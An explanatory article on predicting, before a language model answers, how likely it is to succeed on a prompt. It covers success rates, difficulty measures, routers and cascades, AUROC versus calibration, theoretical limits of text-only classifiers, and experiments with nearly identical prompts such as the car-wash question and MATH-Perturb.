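# Predicting from the prompt whether a language model will succeed, and how difficulty is estimated

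## What success prediction is and what difficulty means

Success prediction is the task of estimating, before a language model answers a prompt, how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, suppose one person wants a coffee from a shop 10 metres away, another wants their car washed at a car wash 10 metres away, and both ask whether to walk or drive. The right answer is "walk" for the coffee and "drive" for the car wash, because the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several phrasings of each question to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as its immediate answer. Based on that comparison, the model had about a 99.98% chance of answering the coffee question correctly, but only about a 0.7% chance for the car wash question.

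The two prompts have almost the same surface form, which is the words, length, format and topic that a reader can pick up without working on the problem. They differ in a requirement that neither prompt states. A predictor that has learned only that short everyday questions tend to be easy would give both a high score and be badly wrong about one.

Such forecasts matter when a system has to commit resources before there is an answer to inspect. A router, for example, picks one model for a prompt before any model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 has a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any stated wish, such as a request to think hard. The same kind of choice arises within a single model, which can use a few words or many thousands to reason before it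 answers. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* describes Claude models that decide for each request whether to reason and how much. Systems that abstain, by declining a question or handing it to a person, also need to estimate when the model is likely to fail.

### Success rates and success labels

A language model usually draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The natural quantity to predict is therefore a probability. The success rate is the probability that a given model, with given settings, answers a given prompt correctly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, write it as an expected value, which in slightly simplified notation is

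s(π, q) = E[ 1(a = y) ], with the answer a drawn from π(· | q).

Here q is the prompt, y is the reference answer and π is the model together with its settings. 1(a = y) equals 1 when the model's answer a matches y and 0 otherwise, so its average over all the answers the model might give is the chance that the model answers correctly. Researchers estimate this chance by asking the model K times and taking the share of correct answers. With K = 5 that share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a finer estimate takes many more runs.

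The settings belong in the definition because they can greatly change the success rate. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with no further instructions and got no correct answers. When instructed to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly 85% of the time. A claim that "Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails this question" is therefore incomplete without the instructions used.

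Most predictors learn from something cruder than a success rate. A success label is the single 0 or 1 that a researcher records after grading one answer, or one vote among several answers. The rule for assigning it matters a good deal. Suppose the success rate on some prompt is 40% and the runs are independent:

| Rule | The label is 1 when | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | that answer is correct | 40% |
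| One greedy answer | the model, always taking the most probable next word, ends at the correct answer | 0% or 100% |
| Majority of 5 | the most frequent of five answers is correct | 32% if only two answers are possible; at least 66% if no two wrong answers agree |
| At least one of 5 | any of the five answers is correct | 92% |

The greedy rule removes randomness, so it gives the same label every time, but that label can hide the fact that the model would succeed on only about half of sampled attempts. Under majority voting, the result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they all differ, two correct answers out of five are enough to win. The at-least-one rule suits programming tasks, where automatic tests can pick a working program out of several attempts. It is much less informative for a user who will get one answer and can't check it. Papers often write the last two rules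 as Maj@K and Pass@K, and predictors trained on them forecast different events.

### Hard for whom?

People use "difficulty" for at least three things here, and they can come apart on the same question.

Difficulty can mean how hard a question is for people. Exam designers measure this by giving the question to students, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) takes its human difficulty values from such field tests. Some benchmarks also include difficulty labels based on human judgment. MATH, a collection of competition problems, has five levels, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has expert ratings. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) cautions that such labels mainly capture what people find hard rather than what current models get wrong.

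A question is hard for one model if that model's success rate on it is low. It can also be hard on average across a population of models, in which case its difficulty depends on which models are in the population.

The test questions of Li and colleagues show all three senses of difficulty. On questions with a hidden requirement, human raters chose the intended action in 96.5% of their ratings. This figure is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions. On the car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination, ten models averaged 73%. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 28%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100%. The car-wash type is therefore hard for Llama 4 Scout, very easy for Claude Opus 4.6 and moderately difficult for models on average, while people find questions with a hidden requirement easy.

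Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. In Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, a third-grade question about a rolling ball, pushed in the direction it is already moving, falls in the hardest tenth of its dataset for models. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films falls in the easiest tenth of another dataset. These rankings come from open models from 2025 or earlier. The ball question may well be easy for newer models, since difficulty depends on which population of models is measured.

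To put a number on average difficulty, researchers often borrow a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. It gives each model one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The logistic function σ converts ability minus difficulty into a probability of success. On a question of difficulty 1, a model of ability 3 has a chance of σ(2), about 88%, and a model of ability 0 has a chance of σ(−1), about 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, which *ZPD Detector* (2026) uses as a reference point in choosing training examples to match a model's level. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together by fitting them to a table of right and wrong answers, with models as rows and questions as columns, as in Cui, Debelak and colleagues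 (2026), *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*.

Giving each model a single ability number is a strong assumption. It implies that the abler model has the better chance on every question, and that two equally able models have the same chance on each question, even if one is better at algebra and the other at errands. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and questions as points in a shared space, where the distance between a model and a question affects the chance of success. If the Rasch model were exactly true, the ablest model would have the best chance of success on every prompt, so a router could save money but could never beat that model's accuracy.

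### Training a predictor

Researchers run the language model on prompts with known answers, grade each output, and label each prompt by whether the model succeeded. They then train a binary classifier on the labeled prompts to estimate, from the prompt, the probability that the model will succeed.

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the prompt must first be converted into numbers. A simple way is to measure features of the text. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) mentions text length, word rarity and syntactic complexity among the rules of thumb for difficulty. A richer option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate neural network produces from a text, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The networks used in *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turn each prompt into between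 384 and 1,024 numbers.

The simplest classifier multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds the results, and applies the same function σ as in the Rasch model to get a forecast p. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. For a forecast of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model succeeds and about 2.3 if it fails, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A language model can also serve as the classifier. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), one form of training example contains the prompt, an instruction to say whether a named model will respond correctly, and then the true "yes" or "no". After training, the classifier receives the prompt and instruction and predicts the "yes" or "no".

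A text-only classifier (some papers say "assessor") predicts success from the prompt's text or embedding, with no input from the model that will answer. It learns about that model only through the labels in its training data. If the answering model changes, or even just its reasoning budget, those labels describe a system that is no longer in use. Other predictors use more information, such as the answering model's internal state after it has processed the prompt.

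### Ranking well and giving the right probabilities

Researchers often score these predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Suppose a model succeeds on two prompts, which the predictor had scored 0.9 and 0.6, and fails on two others, scored 0.7 and 0.2. The predictor correctly orders three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, missing only 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

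AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration concerns their values. A predictor is calibrated if the model succeeds on about 80% of the prompts it scores 0.8, and likewise for every other score. Neither property guarantees the other. A predictor that gives 0.99 to every success and 0.95 to every failure has an AUROC of 1.0, but it is poorly calibrated because the model never succeeds on the prompts scored 0.95. If a model is right 60% of the time overall, a predictor that gives every prompt 0.6 is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

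A company that wants to send the hardest tenth of its prompts to human staff only needs to rank them by difficulty, but a system that weighs a gain in accuracy against a price needs the probability that the model will succeed on each prompt.

### Routers, cascades and the oracle

Lu and colleagues describe most routers as a predictor that scores each available model on the prompt and a selector that picks the model with the best score. To include cost, the selector can compare (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. If λ is 0.2, a strong model with p = 0.9 and c = 1 has a value of 0.52, while a cheap model with p = 0.8 and c = 0.1 has a value of 0.62, so the selector picks the cheap model. But if the predictor is badly calibrated and the cheap model's true chance of success is only 0.5, its value should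 be 0.38, and the selector should have picked the strong model.

A predictor with a high AUROC for each model can also make a bad router, because AUROC for one model compares different prompts, while a router has to compare models on the same prompt. A predictor that gives all models identical scores on each prompt might separate easy prompts from hard ones very well, but it would not help a router choose between the models. Lu and colleagues therefore also compute a measure they call concordance. It counts pairs as AUROC does, but each pair is a model that got a prompt right and a model that got the same prompt wrong.

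A cascade tries a cheap model first. If the attempt looks unreliable, it escalates the prompt, meaning it sends it to a stronger, more expensive model. Unlike a router, a cascade has an actual answer to judge, but it pays for the failed attempts. If the cheap model costs 1 unit, the strong one costs 10, and 30% of prompts escalate, a cascade costs 4 units per prompt on average. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the strong model would cost 3.7 units, plus the cost of the prediction. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) describes a hybrid that can move to any model in the pool after each attempt, rather than following a fixed order.

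The usual standard of comparison is the oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that will answer correctly, if there is one. Its accuracy is the share of prompts that at least one model answers correctly. For example, if model A answers the first three of five prompts correctly and model B answers the third and fourth, then A, the better model, scores 60% and the oracle router scores 80%.

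No real router has access to those labels, so the oracle's accuracy is an upper bound. The bound can be loose because it includes lucky guesses. If three models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 58% of the time, and every such case counts as a success for the oracle even though nothing in the prompt could have predicted it.

### Testing on new kinds of question

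A classifier can get a high AUROC just by recognising which source a problem came from. Suppose a test mixes 100 grade-school sums, of which a model gets 90 right, with 100 olympiad problems, of which it gets 10 right. A classifier that predicts 0.9 for every sum and 0.1 for every olympiad problem has an AUROC of 0.90 and is perfectly calibrated on this test. Within either source, its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every problem the same score.

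Testing on a random fifth of the prompts, set aside from training, would not expose this, because they come from the same two sources. Researchers therefore also test on a held-out dataset, which contains a kind of question absent from the predictor's training data, such as chemistry for a classifier trained on mathematics. Some of these datasets are only partly new. Lugoloobi and colleagues reserve the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, for testing, but their training sets include AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, so the kind of question is familiar. Researchers still need to compare prompts that look alike to find out whether a predictor can tell the coffee question from the car-wash question, even when the dataset is truly unfamiliar.

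## What theory says a classifier can learn from a prompt

A classifier that reads only the prompt faces four limits. No amount of training data or computing power removes the first two: prompts with identical features get identical scores, and no forecast can always match a success label that is partly random. The third applies to yes/no questions, where anyone who can identify the questions a model usually gets wrong can also answer them better than the model does. Fourth, the full text of a prompt usually determines how hard it is for a given model, but working out that difficulty may take about as much computation as solving the problem. This last limit depends on the predictor's resources and has many exceptions.

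### Identical features, identical scores

A classifier computes its score from features, so two prompts with the same features get the same score. Suppose a classifier sees only a prompt's topic and length, and a batch of short questions about errands all have the same values. The model's success rate is 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half. Whatever score f the classifier gives the batch, its expected squared error is

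½(1 − f)² + ½f²

because half of the model's answers in the batch turn out to be correct. The error is smallest at f = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. A forecaster who could tell the two halves apart would say 0.9 and 0.1, for an error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) splits a predictor's error into calibration loss, from scores that are wrong on average, grouping loss, from differences among items that share a score, and irreducible loss, from randomness that no forecast can remove. A calibration check misses grouping loss, which, with squared error, is the variance of the true probabilities among items with the same score. Every success rate in the errand batch is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.16 and the split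 is 0.25 = 0 + 0.16 + 0.09. (The paper's figures would be twice as large because it adds the errors for both outcomes.) In medicine, a calibrated test may give a 60% risk of cancer to a group in which some people certainly have it and the others have a risk of only 20%. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models' confidence scores, where calibration error can be zero because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low.

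Researchers can put a lower bound on grouping loss by using some known property to divide prompts that share a score into groups, then comparing how often the model succeeds in each. If a calibrated predictor gives 0.7 to a set of prompts, and the model succeeds on 60% of one half and 80% of the other, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. A better classifier could avoid this loss if the classifier's own features can separate the two halves, but if those features are identical for all the prompts, no classifier that uses only them can avoid it.

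For routers, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, give the corresponding ceiling. Let Z be everything the router sees before it chooses, and let μₘ(Z) be the average success rate of model m over all prompts with that value of Z. The best accuracy any router can reach is

E[ maxₘ μₘ(Z) ].

Suppose model A always succeeds on one half of the errand batch and always fails on the other, and model B does the reverse. An oracle router scores 100%. A router given only topic and length scores 50% whichever model it picks, because both models average 50% on the batch. If Z takes only a few values, as a task label does, researchers can estimate this ceiling from data, with a confidence interval. If the ceiling is low, the task label isn't enough for good routing, though the full prompt might be.

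Exact collisions are common with word counts and topic labels but rare with embeddings, which differ at least slightly for almost any two texts. Near-collisions are still a practical problem. In the simplest classifier, the weighted sum of features has to rise by 4.4 for the forecast to go from 0.1 to 0.9. If two embeddings are 0.1 apart, the weight vector needs a length of at least 44 to produce that rise. To reproduce Qwen3-32B's success rates on the coffee and car-wash questions, the two sums would have to differ by about 13.5, which at the same distance would require a length of at least 135. Weights that large can also make the scores of other prompts change a lot with tiny differences in wording, and common training methods penalize them. Near-collisions are not a strict limit, because a more flexible classifier with enough examples could still separate close neighbours.

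### Labels that are partly random

Even a predictor that gives every prompt its exact success rate will appear to make mistakes, because a model with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five.

Take 100 prompts with a success rate of 0.8 and 100 with a success rate of 0.4, and sample one answer to each. On average the first group produces 80 successes and 20 failures, and the second produces 40 successes and 60 failures. With 120 successes and 80 failures in total, there are 9,600 pairs of a success and a failure for AUROC to count:

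- In 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs, the success comes from the easier group, and the predictor orders the pair correctly.
- In 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, the success comes from the harder group, and the predictor gets the order wrong.
- In the other 4,000 pairs, both prompts come from the same group. Their scores tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. No predictor can do better on average with these prompts and labels, since the only thing left to predict is chance. For two equally large groups with success rates a and b, where a is the higher, the same count gives

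AUROC = ½ + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b)).

The ceiling depends heavily on how far apart the success rates are, even if the model's overall accuracy stays at 60%:

| Success rates of the two halves | Best possible AUROC | Lowest possible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) shows that if a predictor is calibrated, its predicted probabilities alone determine its expected AUROC. The calculation is the one used above, where each item counts as a success with weight p and as a failure with weight 1 − p. In the paper's example, halving the spread of the risk factor among patients lowers the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.641, although the predictor remains perfectly calibrated. *Risk prediction for individual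 patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 people whose risk scores were exactly right. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around the middle, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 1.

An AUROC of 0.65 on a set of similar questions can therefore mean either that the predictor is poor or that the questions are about equally hard for the model. Comparing AUROCs between two datasets also makes little sense without knowing how widely success rates vary in each.

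Systems that abstain are often compared with a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. In the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, a system that answers only half of the prompts would be 100% accurate under a perfect ordering. Even a predictor with the exact success rates would keep the easier half and be only 80% accurate, so the whole 20-point shortfall comes from noise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, bound such shortfalls by a sum of terms for noise, limited model capacity, wrong ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as a shift in the data. They find that rescaling a predictor's scores does little to reduce the shortfall, because it rarely changes their order. Rescaling also cannot separate prompts that already share a score.

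Researchers can reduce label noise by changing how they define the label. If only two answers are possible and the label is based on a majority vote over five answers, the success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 become chances of about 0.94 and 0.32 that the label is 1. The best possible AUROC then rises from 0.71 to 0.83 with the same model and predictor. Researchers can also grade greedy answers, whose labels are fixed, so label noise doesn't limit the AUROC. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) does this by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

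Noise also raises the oracle router's score by counting lucky answers as successes, and *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) lists the score's dependence on the sampled responses as a limitation. The effect seems to be small in at least one large benchmark. When Lu and colleagues replaced single-answer labels with majority votes over ten answers, the oracle router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best real router remained. If the gap had come mostly from lucky answers, repeated sampling would have removed much more of it.

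### Predicting failure on yes/no questions

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right 70% of the time, but someone can recognise a group, making up a tenth of all the questions, on which it is right only 30% of the time. Reversing the model's answers on that group raises the group's contribution to overall accuracy from 3 percentage points to 7. The other questions still contribute 67, so overall accuracy rises to 74%. In general, reversing the answers on a share s of the questions, where the model's success rate is r, changes accuracy by s(1 − 2r), which is a gain whenever r is below one half.

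Therefore, if a model is already as accurate as possible given some set of inputs and amount of computation, no predictor with the same inputs and computation can pick out a group of questions that the model usually gets wrong. The car-wash question illustrates this because it has only two options, so a rule that recognised when Qwen3-32B would wrongly say "walk" could say "drive" instead. The rule would have to recognise that the car must be at the destination, which is the whole difficulty of the question.

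The argument is rigorous, but it applies only to success rates below one half. Suppose the model's success rate is 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half. Reversing its answers would lower its success rate on both halves, yet a predictor that tells the halves apart would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for predicting success. A very good model can therefore be predictably worse on some questions, as long as its success rate on them stays above one half.

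Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, give a more general result that also covers those weak spots. They study models that give a probability p(x) that the answer to question x is yes. A loss function measures how bad that probability was once the answer is known. With squared loss, the model's own probability implies an expected loss of p(x)(1 − p(x)). A loss predictor tries to estimate the loss more accurately than that, and its advantage is the resulting reduction in mean squared error.

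To see how this relates to flipping, suppose the 70% model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its own estimate of its loss is always 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. On the recognisable tenth, where "yes" is right only 30% of the time, the average loss is 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.37. On the rest it is about 0.19. A loss predictor that gives these two values has an advantage over the model's own estimate, and the large disagreement between them on the tenth shows where the model should have given "yes" a probability of 0.3.

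Ordinary calibration would not reveal this error, since the model predicts 0.7 and is right 70% of the time overall. Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses question topics as an example. If medicine is one of the groups, the predicted scores have to be right on average for medical questions too. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups guarantees a low loss, which calibration alone does not.

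Formally, each group corresponds to a test function c, which can depend on the question and on the model's probability. The multicalibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − p(x)) · c(x, p(x))]| over all the test functions under consideration, where y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Gollakota and colleagues fix a class of loss predictors and build the test functions from it. They then prove that

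½ A ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √A′

where A is the largest advantage of any loss predictor in the class, and A′ is the largest advantage in a slightly extended class. So a predictor that beats the model's own estimate of its loss always points to probabilities that need correcting, and any error of this kind in turn gives a better loss predictor. An appendix extends the theory to other losses, which can include simply being right or wrong. The extension assumes that no blanket substitution would improve the model, such as answering "dog" every time it says "cat".

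A model can estimate its own loss perfectly and still predict badly. If it always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, its squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so its loss estimate is exact even if the right answer is always yes.

Gollakota and colleagues also tested the theory on two tables of bank customers, predicting loan defaults in one and responses to a marketing campaign in the other. They trained six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage over models with higher multicalibration error, and almost none over well-calibrated models such as logistic regression and random forests. These results support the theory well in the setting it was written for, but free-form text is very different from a table with a few dozen columns.

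The theorem suggests comparing a text-only classifier on yes/no questions with the answering model's own confidence, which is a more demanding baseline than chance. If the classifier does better, the text of the question can be used to improve the model's probabilities. This is possible because a language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be multicalibrated. The improvement need not change any answers. Learning that a model is right 55% of the time on one topic and 75% on another corrects its probabilities but gives no reason to reverse its answers on either topic.

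A loss predictor may also have information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere and also has the patients' medical histories. A text-only classifier rarely has this advantage, because the language model receives the same prompt, but the classifier does have the success labels.

### Knowing that an answer is missing

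With more than two possible answers, rejecting the model's answer is no longer enough to identify the right one. Suppose a model correctly answers 30% of some recognisable group of four-option questions. The right answer is among the other three options 70% of the time, but a random choice among them is right only 23% of the time, which is worse than keeping the model's answer. Switching at random helps only if the success rate is below 25%, or below 1/k for k options. For a question about someone's birthday, with 365 possible dates, the threshold is about 0.3%.

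On open questions, it is often possible to predict that a model will fail, but the only remedies are to abstain or use a stronger model. OpenAI's web page about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small model that hasn't learned Māori but can still correctly answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. The paper itself uses birthdays to show why it is harder to judge whether a given answer is valid. No pattern links names to dates, so a classifier can't learn to tell a true birthday from a false one unless it has seen the fact. It is much easier to detect that a name is obscure and that the model probably hasn't learned the date.

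Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose how a language model could acquire this kind of self-knowledge. They sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose that on questions with a confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its training loss by making that answer slightly less probable. Training on ordinary text should remove such easy gains, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed, even if it cannot identify which answer is right.

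Only one of the three steps in this explanation has been fully proved, but the experiments fit the explanation. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, models that had only been pretrained on text were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. The explanation would lead us to expect this, because a model often can't tell what answer a long calculation will give before doing it.

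### Information that takes work to extract

A predictor that reads the entire prompt has no exact collisions, because different prompts always give it different inputs. For a given prompt, the model, its settings and the correct answer determine the success rate. Anyone with the correct answer could run the model 100 times and estimate that rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. A text-only classifier has to estimate it without running the model or using the correct answer.

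Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure, introduced in earlier work by other researchers, that takes such constraints into account. Their example is a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Encrypting the sentences removes no information in the classical sense defined by Claude Shannon, because that definition allows unlimited computation, including whatever is needed to break the code. For the program, however, the task becomes far harder. Usable information is defined relative to a family V of predictors:

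I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

A predictor's penalty on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family V can achieve without seeing the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty when the predictor sees X. The difference is the number of bits about Y that the family can extract from X.

Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly take Y to be the correct answer to a task and V to be the type of model being tested. The same definition works for success prediction if Y is the success label and V is a family of classifiers. In the errand batch, half of the answers are correct, so the penalty without any input is 1 bit. Classifiers that see only topic and length do no better, so their usable information is zero. A predictor that can distinguish prompts with a success rate of 0.9 from those with a rate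 of 0.1 has a penalty of about 0.47 bits, so it extracts about 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits are label noise, which no family of classifiers can predict.

Processing an input can never add Shannon information about the label, but it can add usable information. Decrypting a text, computing an embedding and working through a problem all do this. For example, suppose a model replies "prime" whenever it is asked whether a number slightly above one million and ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is prime. About 18% of such numbers are prime, so the model is right about 18% of the time. Predicting whether it will be right about a particular number means working out whether that number is prime.

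A predictor that does no arithmetic gives every number a score of 0.18, for an AUROC of 0.5. If it checks for divisibility by 3, it can rule out a third of the numbers, and the AUROC rises to about 0.70. Checking for divisibility by 7 as well raises it to about 0.76. To rule out 1,022,117, which is 1,009 × 1,013, the predictor would have to continue through all 169 primes up to 1,009. The digits determine the answer from the start, but the predictor can use a little more of that information after each division.

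In this example, predicting success is exactly as hard as solving the problem, because the model always gives the same answer. This isn't true in general, because a forecast only has to be a probability, and an easily computed clue can be enough for a good one. For example, the number of digits alone is enough to predict that a model working without tools will fail to factor a 600-digit product of two large primes. In satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets a list of constraints, the ratio of constraints to variables is a good indicator of difficulty.

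Being able to solve a problem is not always enough to predict whether a model will solve it either. Most people see at once that the car has to go to the car wash, but to predict whether Qwen3-32B will answer correctly, they would also need to know something about how it tends to respond. A classifier can learn such tendencies from success labels without being able to solve the problems itself, provided that the tendencies are related to features of the prompt that it can use.

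Evidence from inside language models supports the same conclusion. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained simple probes on models' internal states after the models had read a question but before they wrote anything. Running such a probe takes very little computation compared with generating an answer. Probes trained on trivia predicted success on several other kinds of factual question, so at least some of the relevant information is available before the model starts to answer. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, the probes did little better than chance. This is consistent with the argument from computation, but it could also mean that the direction the probes learned from trivia doesn't work for arithmetic.

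When a classifier fails, the prompt may lack the information it needs, or the classifier may not have learned to use that information. Shihab and colleagues tested routers on eight small open models and four benchmarks, where an oracle would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. They stress that this does not prove that the prompts lack the information. The right rule may lie outside the family of classifiers they tried, or training may have failed to find it. Lu and colleagues found that more training data helps only a little, even in combination with larger and fine-tuned text encoders. Proving that no classifier using a practical amount of computation could do better would require a lower bound on the computation needed, and none of these works provides one for natural-language prompts.

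## Experiments with nearly identical prompts

Researchers make a small edit to a question and give both versions to the same models to see how much success rates can differ between similar prompts. One reliable pair, such as the coffee and car-wash questions, is enough to show that similarly worded prompts can differ greatly in difficulty. But even a large collection of such pairs cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, because researchers choose the edits, often expecting models to struggle with them.

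Many of the best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have closed some of the gaps.

### Different numbers or names

The mildest edit changes only the numbers or names in a question. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 grade-school maths questions into templates and filled each 50 times with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and took this as a sign of weak reasoning.

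That conclusion now looks too strong. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others, and found a significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. A test built on 100 questions can easily miss a small drop, so the other models may still have been slightly worse on the variants. A success predictor could fairly easily account for the larger numbers by counting digits.

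Accuracy varied much more on a short puzzle. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina et al., 2024) asked models questions such as "If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, how many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. Four versions of the puzzle differed only in the numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right more than 30% of the time on some versions and far less often on others. Arithmetic is an unlikely cause, since the only calculation is adding one. Even in 2024, not every model had this problem. On a harder family puzzle with six versions, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did well on all of them, while the smaller o1-mini scored close to zero.

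### One changed condition

A small edit can also make the usual method fail. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways, both of which change the answer. After a simple edit, usually a new number, the original method still works. A hard edit changes as little text as possible, but the problem then needs a different, more difficult method.

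In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true in a third of the consecutive cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts. In three of its ten wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one.

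Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, with these results (accuracy in %):

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| Average of all 18 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 34.1 |

On average, simple edits lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and hard edits by almost 20. Huang and colleagues converted every problem into an embedding and used each edited problem to search for its original among all 279. The search would score 1 if the correct original always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It scored 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones. By this measure, hard edits can be matched to their originals almost as reliably as simple edits, so the text contains little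 sign of the difference in difficulty that a success predictor would need to detect.

For o1-mini, a predictor given only whether a problem was an original or a hard edit would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on an equal mix of the two. A classifier might be able to tell the two apart despite their close embeddings, since many hard edits make visible changes, such as higher powers or larger numbers. Huang and colleagues did not train a success predictor on their pairs, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference such a predictor could detect.

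The resemblance can mislead the models. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example, nearly all models did better on the simple edits. On the hard edits, the example helped with some problems but made models fail others they had previously solved, and for most models the net gain was less than 5 points.

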